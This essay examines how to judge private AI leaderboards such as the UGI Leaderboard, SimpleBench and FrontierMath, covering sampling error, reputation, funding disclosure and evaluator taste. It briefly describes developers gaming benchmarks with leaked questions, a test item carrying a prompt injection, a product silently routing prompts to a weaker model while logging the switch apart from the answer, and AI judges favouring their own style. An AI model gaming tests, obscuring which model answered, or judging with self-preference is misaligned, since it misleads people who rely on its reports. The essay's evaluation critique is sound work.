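Many people judge an unfamiliar leaderboard by whether its ranking resembles those of better-known ones. This can expose serious mistakes. If a private mathematics test ranked models in an order unrelated to every other mathematics test, the most likely cause would be a faulty answer key or script. Comparing rankings is less effective at catching dishonesty, because someone inventing scores could copy the general order from an existing leaderboard.

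Strong agreement between a private test and an open one is hard to interpret. The private test may measure its subject well, or it may only repeat what the open test already measures, which makes it of little use. Both tests could also share a flaw, such as a preference for long answers. Tests tend to agree on a leaderboard that includes both tiny and very large models, because large models do better at almost everything, so a comparison among the top ten is more informative. The choice of questions may also produce some of the agreement, as when DontPlanToEnd based the old intelligence score on questions whose results correlated with model size. Agreement is informative only if the tests are independent, and darkc0de's index is bound to resemble the UGI ranking because it uses the same scores.

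If a private test and an open one give different results, the private test may be wrong, the open one may be contaminated, or the two may measure different things. A useful new test should sometimes give different results from existing ones, because otherwise it would add no new information.

Chance also lowers agreement, especially on short tests. Suppose the true pass rates of the models on a leaderboard average 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A test with eleven questions would add random error of about 12 points. Its scores would then have a correlation of only about 0.64 with those of an error-free test of the same skill, where 1 means perfect agreement. With 65 questions, the correlation would be about 0.90, and with 200 about 0.96. A correlation of 0.6 with another test of the same skill would therefore be quite good for the old willingness score but worrying for SimpleBench.

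Before comparing two tests, it helps to decide where their results should agree. A willingness score should be roughly consistent with other people's counts of refusals, but it need not match a mathematics ranking, because companies can train very capable models to refuse. If it did match, the score might be rewarding ability. The old UGI scores had the opposite problem. DontPlanToEnd acknowledged that almost every question was designed to provoke a refusal, so a knowledgeable but cautious model could lose intelligence points by declining to answer.

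### Sample questions and repeat runs

When an evaluator publishes a few questions, as SimpleBench does, readers can look for wrong answers and ambiguous wording, and judge whether the questions test what the evaluator claims. They learn much less about the quality of the hidden questions. If a reader checks ten sample questions and finds nothing wrong, up to 28% of the hidden ones could still be faulty (95% Wilson interval). This assumes that the evaluator picked the ten at random, but most people would rather show their better work.

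Readers can also run a model on the sample and compare the result with its published score on the hidden set. If the model does much better on the sample, it may have trained on those questions, or the sample may be easier. Ten questions can reveal only a very large gap, since even a perfect score is compatible with a true pass rate of 72%. Equal scores don't prove that the hidden questions are still secret, because both sets may have leaked. ARC Prize's version of this check is stronger because it uses many more public tasks and tracks the gap over time.

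If an evaluator repeats a test and publishes the result of each run, readers can see how much the score depends on chance differences in the model's replies. A very wide spread in scores may point to a fault in the set-up, such as a script that sometimes fails to find the answer in a reply.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that models reached through an API don't give fully repeatable answers, even at temperature zero. According to *GYROval* (2026), the company ran a large open model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different replies. *M-GATE* (2026) reports that reruns can shift accuracy by a few points. The shifts are largest for reasoning models, because an early difference can grow over the long chain of thought they write before answering. A private score that moves by two or three points on a rerun is therefore not a sign of carelessness.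 But a score that hardly moves isn't necessarily accurate, since the same questions can favour the same model every time.

### Model families and sudden jumps

Models often come in families, such as a large and a small version trained in the same way, and the large one should usually do better on questions about knowledge or reasoning. If a leaderboard repeatedly puts the small one ahead, the evaluator may have mixed up some results or used bad settings for one of the models. A single reversal is weak evidence of a mistake, because on a test with 65 questions, a model with a true pass rate of 75% will beat one with 80% about a fifth of the time if their failures are unrelated.

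Checking whether newer or larger models outscore others in their family is a poor test of ratings for willingness or writing style, because a developer may deliberately make a newer model more cautious, and a larger model won't necessarily write more appealing stories. In *Added to the UGI leaderboard*, a Hugging Face discussion, a user noticed that a follow-up model had a slightly higher UGI score than the original but a lower writing score. The user wondered whether DontPlanToEnd's preferences had changed between the two ratings, which couldn't be determined from the scores alone.

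A jump in a model's private score after a new release is more suspicious if the model hasn't improved on other tests of the same skill. The questions may have leaked, or the developer may have trained on similar ones. But the model may also have improved at something the other tests miss, or the evaluator may have changed the questions or settings. To separate these explanations, someone has to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the improvement carries over.

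Score gains can also be smaller than they look. SimpleBench's website gives a score of 81.9% for a model it calls Claude Fable, and Tabbit later listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6%. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error for a single run of 200 questions would be about 2.7 points, so the 4.7-point gain could be luck. A paired comparison of the five-run averages might well show a real improvement, but readers would need the individual results to make one.

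### Running a small test of one's own

Readers with access to the models can write their own questions and see whether they get a similar ranking. One user in *Next Leaderboard Update Plans* had done something like this and disagreed with the leaderboard. It gave Tiger Gemma v2 a willingness score of 8.5 and UnslopNemo v2 a 10, but the user's own tests found Tiger Gemma less censored than UnslopNemo. DontPlanToEnd found the discrepancy hard to diagnose and suggested that more questions would help. The system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model), prompt template or model settings might also have made the models behave differently.

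Chance is enough to explain the difference. A gap of 1.5 points on an eleven-question test is only one or two questions, and the user didn't report how many questions the private comparison used. Quantization seems a less likely cause, at least if it affects willingness about as much as knowledge. DontPlanToEnd tested models at roughly four bits per number. In another user's figures for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, going from eight bits to about four lowered the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by only 0.6 points.

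Small replications can detect large differences but not small ones. A simple method is to give two models the same questions and count only those that one passes and the other fails. If there are five such questions and all favour the same model, the p-value is about 0.06, and with six out of six it is about 0.03. Miller estimates that, under fairly favourable assumptions, detecting a true difference of three points 80% of the time takes about 970 questions, far more than most people would care to write.

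To reproduce a published score, rather than just the ranking of two models, a reader also needs to match the evaluator's settings. If the results differ, the cause may be the questions, the settings or the marking, and an outsider may be unable to tell which. The reader's own results may still be the better guide to which model to use, because the reader's questions come from the work they want done.

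Casual impressions are weaker evidence than even a small test. In *The new leader is fantastic!*, SicariusSicariiStuff praised the new version of the UGI Leaderboard, and another user was pleased that it ranked their favourite models very high. This supports the ranking somewhat if the user chose those models independently, but if they found them through the old leaderboard, it mostly shows that the two versions agree. For a fairer check, a user could compare models' answers to the same requests after someone else has hidden the models' names, and look at the leaderboard only afterwards.

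## How does a lone evaluator gain or lose a reputation?

Few readers will run the checks in the last section. Most decide whether to believe a hidden test based on whether they trust the person who wrote it. They judge that person by whether earlier rankings matched their own experience of the models, whether the evaluator adds new models soon after release, and how the evaluator answers critics. Some also want to know who funds the evaluator.

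These signs are useful because they are hard to fake for long. An evaluator who marks carelessly or makes up scores will eventually put a bad model near the top, and people who try that model will complain. Someone who has posted results for two years has given readers many chances to catch this, and has an audience to lose. But users only notice large mistakes, such as a third-ranked model that is hopeless at their work, and not a difference of two points.

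### What forum users look for

In April 2026, programmers on the forum Hacker News discussed Google's new models in a thread called *Google releases Gemma 4 open models*. A user named nabakin argued that companies can easily fake results on public benchmarks, and gave more weight to private tests and to LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Another user, moffkalast, thought LMArena had become too easy to game and brought up oobabooga's old ranking instead, while noting that it was a "black box" and had fallen behind new releases. The same user thought people would need many such tests, since any one might favour a particular use, or its maker might sell the questions to a company with "more VC money than sense".

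moffkalast didn't accuse oobabooga of getting a score wrong. The ranking had simply stopped covering the models that people were choosing between. An unpaid evaluator can easily lose standing in this way, because every new release means more work and readers soon stop visiting a leaderboard without the latest models.

nabakin then went looking for private tests and came back with twelve. Two of them, SimpleBench and the UGI Leaderboard, are the work of hobbyists. nabakin wrote that the search company Kagi has a test that "is fully private", but that the UGI Leaderboard "claims to be". It's only one comment, but it suggests that a pseudonymous evaluator has to work harder than a company to be believed.

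The list also included Epoch AI's FrontierMath. Less than six weeks later, Epoch AI posted a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June it released *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, which corrected 135 problems and dropped 12, together 42% of the full set. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted those problems. Forum users couldn't see the questions, so they had no way to spot the errors and could infer very little about the quality of the answer key from a good reputation.

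Epoch AI handled the correction well. It announced the problem before it had a fix, listed the changes by date, and kept the old version available for comparison, all of which a hobbyist can do with a text file.

### A result that fell apart

Later that April, BridgeMind, the team behind a benchmark called BridgeBench, announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed", meaning that Anthropic had quietly weakened it, and wrote that the benchmark had "just proved it". According to BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, the model's score on the team's hallucination test, which looks for made-up information, had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% in a week, and its rank had dropped from second to tenth.

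The computer scientist Paul Calcraft noticed that the two scores came from different sets of tasks. According to Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 'Nerfed' Criticized*, BridgeMind used six tasks in the first run and 30 in the second. On the six tasks common to both, the model's score fell by only about two points. Calcraft called BridgeMind's claim "incredibly bad science". If BridgeMind had released only the two totals, as hobbyists with private tests often do, he could not have compared results on the same tasks, and the claim would have been much harder to refute.

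Some readers believed the result because it matched what they already thought. When bratao (2026) posted the claim on Hacker News, a user called Reubend objected that the website didn't give the number of runs and that models normally vary from one run to the next. Another user, slurpyb, asked what Reubend was doing to avoid noticing "the total degradation" since the winter. A third took the score as confirmation of everyday experience. The last two may have been right that the model had got worse, but BridgeMind's comparison was not good evidence of that.

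BridgeMind is a team, and a person working alone has no colleague to catch this sort of mistake.

A hobbyist's result is usually harder to confirm than to overturn, because confirming it requires rerunning the hidden test, which often only the evaluator can do. When a reader's own tests contradicted the UGI Leaderboard's score for Tiger Gemma, for example, nobody could establish who was right. Often the closest thing to confirmation is indirect evidence, such as an obscure model doing surprisingly well on a private test and later doing well elsewhere.

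A company's actions can also lead careful evaluators to publish wrong scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article from June 2026, describes outsiders' tests of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's filters screened every prompt for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts. The coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so an evaluator who used it and didn't search the logs would have published a mixture of two models' results under one name.

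### Why a good name can mislead

People like a leaderboard for many reasons besides accuracy. Those who clicked "like" on the UGI Leaderboard could not have checked its answer key. Some probably liked it because it covers models that other leaderboards ignore, which is a good reason to like it but isn't evidence that its scores are accurate.

Readers also tend to trust a ranking that puts their favourite model first. This is reasonable if they chose that favourite by using the models for their own work, but they may have chosen it based on the same launch announcements and forum threads that the evaluator reads. An evaluator could please most people by ranking the famous models in the expected order. A surprising ranking that turns out to be right is more impressive. To judge an evaluator fairly, readers could write down the leaderboard's oddest results and check whether they still seem right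 three months later.

A good record also means less when many people are making predictions. Suppose 100 hobbyists run leaderboards that are no better than tossing a coin, and each predicts five times which of two new models users will prefer. About three will be right all five times. Those three will gain readers, while many of the others will lose interest or delete their pages. Nobody keeps a register of abandoned leaderboards, so it's hard to tell how common this is, but anyone who looks only at the survivors will overrate hobbyist tests in general.

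The same thing can happen within one project. An evaluator may write several sets of questions, find that some produce a silly ranking, and publish the set whose ranking looks sensible. This could be honest quality control, since a silly ranking often means the questions are bad. But choosing this way also makes the final ranking agree with common opinion more than the evidence justifies, and readers never see the discarded sets.

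### Pseudonyms

DontPlanToEnd, llm2014 and oobabooga all use pseudonyms. This is especially useful for a test like the UGI Leaderboard, whose questions cover subjects that an employer might not want associated with its staff. A pseudonym can also protect an evaluator from harassment by people angry about a ranking.

An evaluator can earn trust under a pseudonym as well as under a legal name if they keep using it. oobabooga has a well-known program and years of goodwill under one name, and would lose a lot by faking results. The owner of a three-week-old account has much less to lose, because they could drop the name after a scandal and start again under another. Readers also can't tell whether the same person runs two pseudonymous leaderboards that seem to confirm each other.

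*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that evaluators report six kinds of information alongside their results: the auditor's identity, the evaluation's scope, its methodology, the auditor's access to resources, the integrity of the process and any review of the work. But readers mostly want an evaluator's name so they can check for conflicts of interest, and an evaluator can disclose those without giving a name. An anonymous evaluator could write, for example, "I work in insurance and have never taken money from an AI company." Readers couldn't verify this, but a lie would be easy to prove if the evaluator's identity later came out.

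### The FrontierMath dispute

The best-documented dispute over an evaluator's undisclosed interests involves an institute, Epoch AI, which announced its FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 and kept the problems unpublished. According to Fortune (2025), Epoch AI said models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25%. The same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, which the first four versions had not mentioned.

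In January 2025 a pseudonymous contractor for Epoch AI published a LessWrong post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch AI had told the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's problems to sign confidentiality agreements and to keep their work out of emails and online editors. According to the contractor, Epoch AI had not told them that OpenAI was funding the project. The contractor had also heard second-hand that OpenAI had the problems and answers.

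Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, confirmed most of this in a reply to the post. He wrote that OpenAI had access to "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. The contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the arrangement until around the launch of o3, and he said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. He also said there was a holdout set of problems that OpenAI had not seen, for checking its results. But Elliot Glazer, the project's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that his team was still developing that set. Glazer believed OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before running its own evaluation.

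Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms of its contract with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions for a holdout set of 50 problems. Epoch AI had agreed to keep the funding from the public, but it could have told the contributing mathematicians much more than it did. It acknowledged that the contract had never stopped it from telling them that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

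OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3. Commenters on LessWrong still worried that a company can benefit from a test without training on it. With its own copy, OpenAI could run many experimental models on the problems and keep the changes that raised the score, while its competitors could only learn how their finished models had done. Several commenters wanted the promise in writing. One of the mathematicians doubted that this would help much, since outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI was keeping the promise. Another commenter replied that a written contract would at least create a legal risk if a whistleblower revealed a breach.

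The economist Paul Romer was more pessimistic in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. He argued that a company competing to dominate a market has little reason to worry about its reputation for honesty, because by the time customers learn that a claim was false, the company is too far ahead to catch and they have nowhere else to go. Romer gave no direct evidence that the o3 score was false, but he had a good objection to the holdout set. If Epoch AI could find mathematicians to solve the 50 problems, OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve them too.

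Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never allow an independent assessment of o3. Epoch AI now runs OpenAI models on the private problems itself, so he was probably too pessimistic about independent testing. But OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

His argument about reputation applies much less to hobbyists, because their readers can switch to another leaderboard in seconds. Epoch AI also depends on trust, and it seems to have recovered from the dispute, since nabakin was recommending FrontierMath 15 months later. Epoch AI now mentions OpenAI's funding and access on FrontierMath's page. It has also committed to disclosing industry sponsorship and data access in general, and it tells readers that it invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks.

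One LessWrong commenter objected only to Epoch AI's concealment of OpenAI's funding and access, not to the funding or access themselves. A hobbyist could avoid the same trouble by refusing any deal that they can't announce straight away. They should disclose both who paid and who has seen the questions, because Epoch AI's first acknowledgement of OpenAI's support didn't mention that OpenAI had access to the problems.

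### Who pays for professional evaluations?

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, an ICML 2026 paper, traces the evaluations in 75 public system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders. Of the 519 evaluations it maps, 68% were run by developers on their own models and the rest, about 166, by outsiders. The same few outside evaluators kept appearing in different developers' reports, and some had received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

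The outside evaluators' funding came from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was significantly more concentrated than expected by chance. The analysis covered only disclosed funding, so an arrangement like Epoch AI's before December 2024 would not have appeared. A hobbyist's leaderboard that no developer cites would also have been missing.

These figures make hobbyists look better. A person who has a day job outside the AI industry and pays for their own tests may have fewer conflicts of interest than a professional evaluator. But independence doesn't make a test good, and readers have to take the hobbyist's word that they are independent unless they can find out who the hobbyist is.

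### Money and favours for individuals

A small test takes little money but a lot of time. *Our Experience Running Independent Evaluations on LLMs* reports the costs of AI4Math, an open set of 105 university-level mathematics problems in Spanish. The team spent $1,750 on prizes for people who wrote problems and $290 on computing, mostly API credits. It estimated that a similar project would take about three full-time people three to four months. At these prices, $300 in free credits from a company would cover a hobbyist's whole computing bill for a test of that size. The hobbyist might then hesitate to publish anything that could end the arrangement.

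Early access is probably worth more than credits, because people want to read about a new model on the day it comes out. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer with a popular blog about AI, was one of five developers whom OpenAI invited to its headquarters to try GPT-5 before its release. He signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI paid him for a couple of hours of filmed work with the model. Microsoft later covered his flight, hotel and some dinners for another preview, but did not pay him for his time. Willison told his readers about both arrangements. Nothing suggests that either company influenced what he wrote, but companies can choose whom to invite, so a blogger who hopes for another invitation has a reason to be polite.

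Evaluators can also ask readers for money. Willison charges $10 a month for a newsletter that everyone else can read for free a month later. When many people each give a small amount, no single donor has much influence. But subscribers may prefer results that favor the models they already use, and an evaluator who depends on them will know this. If only subscribers can see the results, as with some of oobabooga's, fewer people can notice mistakes.

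The influence of a possible job is harder for readers to see. An evaluator who would like to work for an AI company may go easy on its models long before anyone makes an offer. Few people would disclose on their website that they hope to be hired.

moffkalast's fear that an evaluator might sell the questions came without an example. A rough price is possible to work out, though. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion used Epoch AI's job adverts to estimate that it paid $300 to $1,000 for each FrontierMath problem. At that rate, 200 hidden questions would be worth $60,000 to $200,000. AI4Math's prize money comes to about $17 per problem, or $3,300 for 200, and most hobbyist questions are probably closer to that. A developer could get similar questions for the same price without doing anything underhand, so it would only buy the real ones to raise its score on that particular leaderboard.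 For a leaderboard with a few thousand readers, this hardly seems worth the risk.

### What one person could declare

In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) suggested that private evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" declaring their conflicts of interest. They were mainly concerned with data companies such as Scale AI, which have a reason to write tests that favor the developers who buy their training data. They compare this with finance, where regulations require firms to separate divisions whose interests conflict. People who work alone have no divisions to separate, so disclosure matters more for them.

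Willison's disclosures page is a good model for individual evaluators, although he wrote it for a blog rather than a benchmark. He lists his sources of income and the companies that have sponsored his work. He says nobody pays him to write about particular topics, and promises to announce it if that changes. He calls his credibility one of his "most valuable assets".

An evaluator should address some matters that a blogger can leave out. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum has proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluators on model access, contingent compensation (pay that depends on the result) and recusal (standing aside when there is a conflict of interest). A hobbyist who earns a commission when readers subscribe to the top-ranked model has a contingent compensation problem, even if no company has ever contacted them. A hobbyist who works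 for an AI company can recuse themselves by leaving their employer's models off the leaderboard.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) includes the principle that those who pay for evaluations should not control them. In its plan, a separate administrator collects the money and pays evaluators when they reach agreed milestones, without seeing their findings. A lone evaluator can't build such a system, but can agree on a fixed fee before running a test and refuse to let the sponsor approve the results.

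A statement for an imaginary hobbyist might read:

> I work in IT for a hospital. I haven't applied for a job at an AI company, and I own no AI shares except through index funds. Readers donate about $140 a month. Company A gave me $500 in API credits in March, and I paid for the rest. Company B flew me to a launch event in June and let me test its model five days early. I agreed not to publish before the release, but it had no say over my results. I get no commission from any company. I haven't sold or shared the questions, but every company whose API I use receives them, and Company C also receives the answers because I use its model for marking. I last updated this statement on 1 December 2026.

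This takes less than an hour to write and reveals none of the questions. It also works under a pseudonym, with a vaguer description of the job if necessary. Readers would still have to take most of it on trust. But an insider can more easily contradict a specific claim, such as the $500 in credits, than a general promise to be independent, so lying about it is riskier for the evaluator.

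## How do the evaluator's own tastes and values shape the results?

An evaluator with no money at stake still has to decide what to test, what makes an answer good and how much each kind of answer should count. These decisions can change a ranking even if every mark is accurate. The UGI Leaderboard is a good case study because DontPlanToEnd openly explained many of the choices, including some that readers then criticised.

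In 2024, the leaderboard had about 65 questions, and part of the score depended on how DontPlanToEnd rated stories. It now has separate scores for general intelligence and writing, and it also reports each model's political leanings.

### Choosing the subject

The older UGI score was an average over five subjects that models often refuse to discuss: frowned-upon activities, internet culture and information, uncomfortable statistics, offensive stories and jokes, and political controversies. DontPlanToEnd was writing for people who kept running into refusals, so someone with different needs, such as an accountant choosing a model for tax questions, would have little use for this list.

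Some of the old questions reflected narrower interests. To test how well a model makes recommendations, DontPlanToEnd gave it about 300 of one person's anime ratings and asked it to predict that person's ratings of other titles. But knowledge of anime also raised a model's score, and the result depended on how predictable that one person was. DontPlanToEnd acknowledged that several people's lists would have worked better, and planned to add many more.

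DontPlanToEnd clearly defined the UGI score as the amount of controversial information that a model knows and is willing to give. But someone who sees only the words "general intelligence" in the test's name could easily expect something much broader.

### Choosing the questions

Within a subject, an evaluator also chooses how extreme the questions are. A model that answers all but the most extreme questions scores 90% if those make up a tenth of the test, and 50% if they make up half.

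In the Hugging Face discussion of late 2024, AphidHf, the reader who had worked out the number of willingness questions, suggested sorting the questions in each subject from mild to extreme. DontPlanToEnd would then add milder ones until even the most cautious model answered something, and more extreme ones until even the least cautious model refused something. This would get more information out of a short test. But someone would still have to decide which requests are worse, and people with different politics or religions would sort them differently.

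The old intelligence score had a subtler problem. DontPlanToEnd built it from the UGI questions whose results correlated most strongly with model size, measured in parameters (the values a model learns in training). AphidHf called this "circular analysis". If an unusually clever small model passes ten questions that most large models fail, those questions correlate weakly or negatively with size, so they are excluded and the small model gets no credit for them. A large but mediocre model benefits because the remaining questions are the ones that large models tend to pass. AphidHf gave Grok and Falcon as examples of big models that were relatively dumb.

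The rule had some justification, because larger models generally know more, and a question that small models pass and large ones fail may be badly written. DontPlanToEnd had also described the method on the leaderboard, which allowed AphidHf to object to it. DontPlanToEnd replied that they had added the score after testing many of the models, so they hadn't had much to work with.

AphidHf also proposed calculating a model's intelligence score only from the questions it agreed to answer. If a model refuses 40 of 65 questions and gets 20 of the other 25 right, it scores 31% when refusals count as wrong answers and 80% when they are left out. The lower score is more useful to someone who wants answers to such questions, and the higher one to someone who wants to know how much the model knows. AphidHf pointed out that leaving out refusals can produce silly results, since a model that refused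 62 questions and got the other three right would score 100%.

### Deciding what counts as a good answer

On the older willingness questions, a model lost credit for refusing, disobeying its instructions, or adding an ethical disclaimer. A correct answer could therefore lose marks for ending with a paragraph on why the question was immoral. Many users find such paragraphs tiresome, but a parent choosing a model for a teenager might want them.

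DontPlanToEnd also had to decide what to tell the models before the test. The older version gave each model standing instructions, known as a system prompt, that encouraged it to answer, because it seemed unfair to penalise a model for caution that nobody had asked it to drop. But the instructions made a few models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, refuse more often. When planning the new version, DontPlanToEnd leaned towards calculating the main score without them, so that the test was "evaluating the model, not the system prompt".

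Both choices are reasonable. Scores with the instructions show how far a determined user can get, while scores without them show how the model behaves by default. Testing every question both ways would have halved the number of questions, so DontPlanToEnd planned to do this only for the willingness questions.

### When a refusal is the right answer

Some tests reward the behaviour that the UGI Leaderboard penalises. The *Alignment Leaderboard*, a 2026 project, tests 37 behaviours in six categories, and its safety category includes whether a model refuses harmful requests. Suppose a model refused 45 of 50 harmful requests. An evaluator who counted refusals as failures would score it 10%, and one who counted them as successes would score it 90%. If both evaluators ranked a list of models this way, one ranking would be the reverse of the other.

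The two kinds of test use different questions, so a model can do well on both by discussing controversial subjects freely and refusing to help with dangerous ones. But the line between controversial and dangerous is hard to draw. The *AI Governance Benchmark*, a 195-item hobbyist test from 2026, is meant to penalise both wrongly refusing and wrongly helping. Its maker had built a safety filter, which intervened six times. Four times, it blocked plainly harmful requests that the model already refused without the filter. The maker counted the other two as "false blocks". One was a request to analyse the targeting of people relapsing into gambling. The other contained a prompt injection (text planted to hijack the model), and the correct response was to ignore the injection and still answer.

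Under this marking, the filter only made the model worse. Someone who thought the gambling question was too risky to answer would count blocking it as a success, so the filter would have one useful block and one false one.

Political questions raise a similar problem, because evaluators disagree about whether a neutral answer is a good one. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts it as bias when a model expresses personal opinions, covers the sides unequally or escalates a user's charged language. By this standard, OpenAI found its GPT-5 models about 30% less biased than their predecessors. Vetto's 2026 test of election neutrality also treats neutrality as success and checks whether models drift towards the user's opinions over a long conversation.

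DontPlanToEnd wanted to know what models would say if they had to take a side, and considered leaving the "Neutral/Unsure" option out of a planned political test because models might use it to refuse to take part. This decision can change the result a good deal. Suppose a model answers neutrally on 16 of 20 statements and takes the left-wing side on the other four. If its lean is the number of left-wing answers minus the number of right-wing ones, divided by 20, it leans 20% to the left. If the neutral option is removed and the model takes the left-wing side on 12 of those 16 statements and the right-wing side on four, its lean rises to 60%.

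The second figure may reveal a hidden political lean in the model, or it may reflect weak preferences that would never affect an ordinary conversation. Rozado (2025) argues in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* that making a model choose from a fixed set of answers doesn't reflect how people normally use it, and that bias is more likely to show in long, open-ended replies. Rozado adds that any method of measuring political bias is open to criticism. The UGI political test was at least meant not to count toward the main UGI score, so that a model's opinions would not affect its rank.

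Choosing a political scale also requires judgement. DontPlanToEnd first planned to use the Political Compass, which has two axes, because people knew it and could compare models on a simple chart. Readers argued that two axes were too crude. According to *Update app.py*, a change to the leaderboard's code, the newer version shows an overall political lean and 12 separate axes. One reader had suggested combining the axes into a single left-right score, with globalism on the left and isolationism on the right. DontPlanToEnd worried that political sides change their positions on such questions over time, so a combined score would depend on when, and presumably where, someone decided what counted as left.

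### Rating stories

Personal taste is most obvious in the old writing score. DontPlanToEnd asked each model for one story and rated it from 0 to 1 for how well written it was and how well it followed the prompt. DontPlanToEnd then fitted a formula (a regression) to predict these ratings from 13 measures of each text. The UGI score used only the formula's predictions, while a separate writing leaderboard combined them with the personal ratings.

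Three of the measures available to the formula favour varied and fairly difficult prose. A story did better on them if its sentences were less similar to each other on average, if it had a higher SMOG index, which estimates how many years of education a reader needs, and if it had a lower Yule's K, which measures how often a text repeats its words. A good story in short, plain words with a deliberate refrain would do badly on these measures.

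A formula has two advantages over a person: it applies the same standard to every story, and it scores each one without information about which model wrote it. But it can only reproduce the taste in the ratings it was trained on, and it doesn't measure whether the plot makes sense. The old leaderboard described the formula as recognising the styles that people like, although all the ratings came from one person. In the Hugging Face discussion, DontPlanToEnd described it more exactly as a way to find out "what lexical statistics I prefer in a story".

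A formula with 13 inputs can also appear to work by chance. Even if the measures had no connection with the ratings, a standard linear regression on 30 stories would seem to explain about 45% of the variation in the ratings, on average. With 300 stories, this would fall to about 4%. DontPlanToEnd didn't say in the leaderboard's description how many stories were used, so readers couldn't tell how much of the apparent fit was luck.

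An evaluator's standards can also shift. In *Added to the UGI leaderboard*, a user wondered whether DontPlanToEnd's preferences had changed between two ratings. The newer model's creator thought it was possible, since there had been "nothing like" the original model when it came out. An evaluator may tire of a style after seeing it in many models. They could check for this by re-rating some old stories without seeing the earlier scores or the models' names.

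DontPlanToEnd decided to stop scoring stories by hand but was still unsure how to measure appealing writing without bias. AphidHf suggested avoiding the problem by giving models half of a chapter by a well-known author and measuring how closely the continuation matched the original in sentence length, punctuation and vocabulary. A continuation could match closely and still be dull. DontPlanToEnd liked the idea but thought a writing test also had to measure how appealing a model's own style was.

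Other writing tests don't rely on one person's ratings. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes a test that requires ten set elements in each story and has seven AI models grade it on 16 questions about qualities such as character, plot and originality. Averaging seven graders would reduce the random error in a score by about 62% if their errors were uncorrelated. The reduction would be only about 24% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because similar training had given them similar tastes. Later versions of the test no longer give stories absolute grades.

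The 16 questions also reflect the choices of whoever wrote them. Surge AI, a data company with its own writing test, argues that checklists miss much of what people value in writing. A model asked for an eight-line poem about the moon could pass the checklist with a poem that has no surprise or rhythm. *NC Bench*, from Novelcrafter, which makes software for novelists, tests whether models write pleasing, well-structured text that follows "good writing principles", though many novelists would disagree about what those are.

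### When the judge is a model

Bansal and Maini, who proposed that private evaluators declare their financial interests, also ran an experiment on taste. They worried that experts at a data company who both write training answers and judge the trained models may prefer models that have learned to write like them, even when trying to be fair.

Bansal and Maini had two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, play the experts at two imaginary companies. The two models were about equally popular on Chatbot Arena at the time. Each wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions. The researchers then trained one copy of a Mistral model (model A) on GPT-4o's answers and another (model B) on Claude's. Both copies responded to 805 new prompts, and GPT-4o and Claude each chose the better response to every prompt.

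| Judge | Chose model A | Chose model B | Elo of model A | Elo of model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) | 1003 | 996 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) | 959 | 1040 |

The choices in each row add up to 803, and Bansal and Maini don't explain the two missing prompts. Elo, a rating system from chess, uses the gap between two ratings to predict how often each side will win. With GPT-4o as the judge, model A leads by seven points, which predicts that it will win about 51% of the time, but with Claude as the judge, model B leads by 81 points, for a predicted win rate of about 61%. Changing the judge moves each model's rating by 44 points, and Bansal and Maini note that people boast online about much smaller gaps.

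Bansal and Maini measure what they call self-bias by taking the number of times a judge chose the model trained on that judge's answers, subtracting the number of times the other judge chose the same model, and dividing by the sum of the two counts. This gives (407 − 314)/(407 + 314), or 12.9%, for GPT-4o and (489 − 396)/(489 + 396), or 10.5%, for Claude. They conclude that both judges are biased towards their own style, and that the different percentages may mean the judges work differently.

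These figures can't support that conclusion. The numerator must be 93 in both calculations because each judge made 803 choices between the same two models, so if GPT-4o chose model A 93 more times than Claude did, it chose model B 93 fewer times. The percentages differ only because model B won more votes overall, which makes the denominator larger for Claude.

The experiment shows that the two judges have different preferences, since the difference of almost 12 percentage points is far too large to be chance. But it doesn't show which judge is biased. If model B deserved about 61% of the votes, Claude judged fairly and GPT-4o was biased towards model A. If the models were equally good, GPT-4o was about right and Claude was biased. Both judges could also have leaned towards their own model by smaller amounts. Bansal and Maini would have needed an independent standard, such as the choices of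 a large group of people, to tell which is true. Some self-bias is plausible, because earlier work they cite by Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that language models recognise and favour their own writing.

The judges were also models, while Bansal and Maini's argument is mainly about human experts. People may disagree with one another more than two leading AI models do, or be better at setting aside their own style. Bansal and Maini also say they saw no such effect in Scale AI's actual rankings.

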